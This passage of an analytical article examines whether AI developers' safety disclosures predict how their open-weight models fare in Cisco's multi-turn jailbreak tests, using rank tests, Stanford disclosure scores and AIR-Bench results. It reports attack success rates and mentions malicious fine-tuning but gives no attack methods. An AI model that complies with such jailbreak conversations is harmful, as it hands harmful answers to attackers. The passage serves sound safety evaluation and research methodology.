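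Stanford's scores support the claim about Alibaba, which earned no points on risks or safeguards for Qwen 3. They fit less well with Meta's place among the companies that reported safety steps, because Meta earned one of ten points on risks and safeguards, fewer than DeepSeek. However, Stanford scored Llama 4, while Cisco tested Llama 3.3. Microsoft declined to take part in the index, so it has no score to compare with its place in the first group.

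OpenAI studied malicious fine-tuning by retraining private copies of gpt-oss and testing them. The tests estimated the danger but didn't make the released model harder to retrain.

### Whether the two groups behaved differently

If Chang and colleagues' grouping is correct, models from the companies that reported safety steps resisted Cisco's multi-turn attacks better. The average attack success rate against them was 51.7%, compared with 86.2% against the other three. Without the one-billion-parameter Gemma, whose size may account for much of its low rate, the first average rises to 60.3%.

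A rank test can estimate how often chance would produce a difference like this. The seven models get ranks from 1 for the lowest ASR to 7 for the highest:

| Rank | Model | Multi-turn ASR | Reported steps against malicious fine-tuning, according to Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma-3-1B-IT | 25.86% | Yes |
| 2 | GPT-OSS-20b | 39.66% | Yes |
| 3 | Phi-4 | 54.20% | Yes |
| 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.65% | No |
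| 5 | Qwen3-32B | 86.18% | No |
| 6 | Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 87.02% | Yes |
| 7 | Mistral Large 2 | 92.78% | No |

The three models in the second group have ranks 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 16. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven. If reporting had no connection with behavior, all 35 would be equally likely, and four of them have ranks that add up to 16 or more. The probability of a result at least this favorable to Cisco's view is therefore

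p = 4/35 ≈ 0.11

Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05. With only seven models, the test could have met that standard only if every model in the first group had done better than every model in the second, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/35, or about 0.03. Llama 3.3 is the one exception, so the result misses that standard. It is still weak evidence of a connection and shouldn't be treated as evidence against one.

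Small changes to the grouping can raise or lower the probability that chance would produce a result this favorable. Grouping developers by whether they acknowledged safety at all moves Zhipu AI into the first group and lowers the probability to 4/56, or about 0.07. Grouping them by whether they reported steps against malicious fine-tuning moves Zhipu AI into the second group and raises the probability to 12/70, or about 0.17. Without Gemma, the probability is 4/20, or 0.20. Among only the five developers compared here, Google and Meta make up the first group, and the probability is 0.40.

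The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to reporting. The developers in the first are all large American companies, and their four models include the three smallest of the seven.

The multi-turn ASRs in the Cisco tests track model size more closely than they track how much safety work the developers report. Some of the eight models use only part of their parameters for each token: about 4 billion for GPT-OSS-20b, 12 billion for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air and 37 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. Ranking the models by parameters used per token, from Gemma with 1 billion to Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion, gives the same order as ranking them by multi-turn ASR, except that Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.1 are swapped.

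This doesn't establish that size caused the differences, because eight models are few and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the largest Gemma and Qwen models were safer than the mid-sized ones. But before using Cisco's results as evidence that companies with better documentation build safer models, an analyst would have to explain why the number of active parameters predicts the ranking so well.

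### Comparing the same models

Stanford's scores provide a second check that doesn't rely on Cisco's reading of the reports. OpenAI has 7 out of 10 points for risks and safeguards combined, Google 3, DeepSeek 2, Meta and Mistral 1 each, and Alibaba 0. Microsoft and Zhipu AI have no scores.

Companies with more points tended to have models that did better in the Cisco conversations (rank correlation 0.75). However, the scores and the tests are mostly for different models. OpenAI earned its seven points for its closed o3 model, while Cisco tested GPT-OSS-20b, and Google earned its three for Gemini rather than Gemma. Only Alibaba's score and test result are for the same model generation.

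The AIR-Bench results make a better match. They cover Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1, which belong to the same generations that Stanford scored. Here the relation turns around:

| Developer | Disclosure points on risks and safeguards (of 10) | AIR-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.48 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.71 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0.79 |

Alibaba disclosed the least and had the safest model, while DeepSeek disclosed more than Meta and had the least safe one. The rank correlation between disclosure and safety is −0.4. Four models are far too few to show that the two are unrelated, let alone that more disclosure goes with less safe behavior. But the positive relation in the Cisco data does not appear in the one comparison where the documents and the tests cover nearly the same models.

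### Why documents and behavior disagree

Alibaba may have done safety work that it didn't describe in its model reports. Qwen3 235B had the best AIR-Bench average of the four, and the later Qwen3.5 models took the top five places for jailbreak robustness in the aiXamine tests. A company that ignored safety would be unlikely to get both results.

This may be partly because Alibaba published some of the work in its Qwen3Guard report. An analyst who read only the Qwen3 technical report would have missed it.

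Omitting safety results also seems to be normal among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for fewer than 4% of the Chinese models it reviewed. If nearly all developers omit them, readers can learn very little from a missing safety section about how Alibaba differs from DeepSeek.

Llama 3.3 is the opposite case. Meta reported safety work, but the model still gave harmful answers in 87% of the Cisco conversations. The work may have been ineffective, or later training may have undone some of it. Deniz and colleagues describe a case in which distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. A developer could accurately report a large safety effort at one stage and then release a model that had lost most of the benefit.

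Meta's safety work may also have achieved its aim. Llama 3.3 did much better on single messages than in conversation, as would be expected if its refusal training used mainly single requests. Meta may have considered long adversarial conversations the deployer's responsibility.

Even a precise and accurate disclosure may cover only part of a model's behavior. OpenAI reported that GPT-OSS-20b refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the prompts in its own jailbreak evaluation. Chang and colleagues found this roughly consistent with their overall results. It is fairly close to their single-turn result, in which 6.35% of attacks succeeded, but it was a very poor predictor of the model's behavior in multi-turn conversations, where 39.66% succeeded.

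Some safety work targets dangers that refusal tests barely measure. Chang and colleagues credit Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft with steps against malicious fine-tuning, while Cisco tested whether the released models would comply with harmful requests in conversation. Making a model harder to retrain might not change its attack success rate (ASR) at all. Google's "low risk level" for misuse is also compatible with a high ASR, since a model can produce misinformation or insults without knowing enough to help anyone build a weapon.

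Progress on one kind of safety doesn't guarantee progress on another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score of the more than 120 models that Deniz and colleagues tested. It scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. An accurate report on OpenAI's improvements in most areas would have given readers the wrong idea about privacy.

### Explanations chosen after the results

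Chang and colleagues present the link between developers' documents and their models' behavior as a finding. They write that their results "reflected which labs invested in multi-turn alignment", and name Gemma as the model whose developer did. But they don't say how much any lab invested or describe any multi-turn training at Google. They inferred the investment mostly from Gemma's low attack success rate, then used it to explain that low rate.

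The companies' documents can be used to explain almost any test result. Meta is among the companies that reported steps against malicious fine-tuning, and it also told developers using its models to tailor safety to their own uses. Chang and colleagues cited the second statement when Llama 3.3 did badly, but could have cited the first if the model had done well. Mistral's warning about moderation could likewise be used to explain a bad result, but if the model had resisted the attacks, the same warning could have been read as a sign that the company was candid and careful.

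Researchers could avoid this problem by reading the documents before anyone runs the tests. Two people who didn't know the results could record the same items for every model, such as the number of safety examples, the number of outside testers, the developer's own results before and after safety training, and the conditions under which the developer would have cancelled the release. They could then publish a predicted ranking. They should record missing information as missing, not as zero, because Alibaba's results suggest that a developer can do a lot of safety work without reporting it.

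Testing more developers would also help. With seven in each group, there would be 3,432 ways to divide the models, compared with 35 for Cisco's seven, so testers could detect a real difference even if several companies didn't fit the pattern. Testers would also have to choose models of similar size for the two groups. Otherwise, the companies with the fuller reports might again be the ones whose tested models were smaller.
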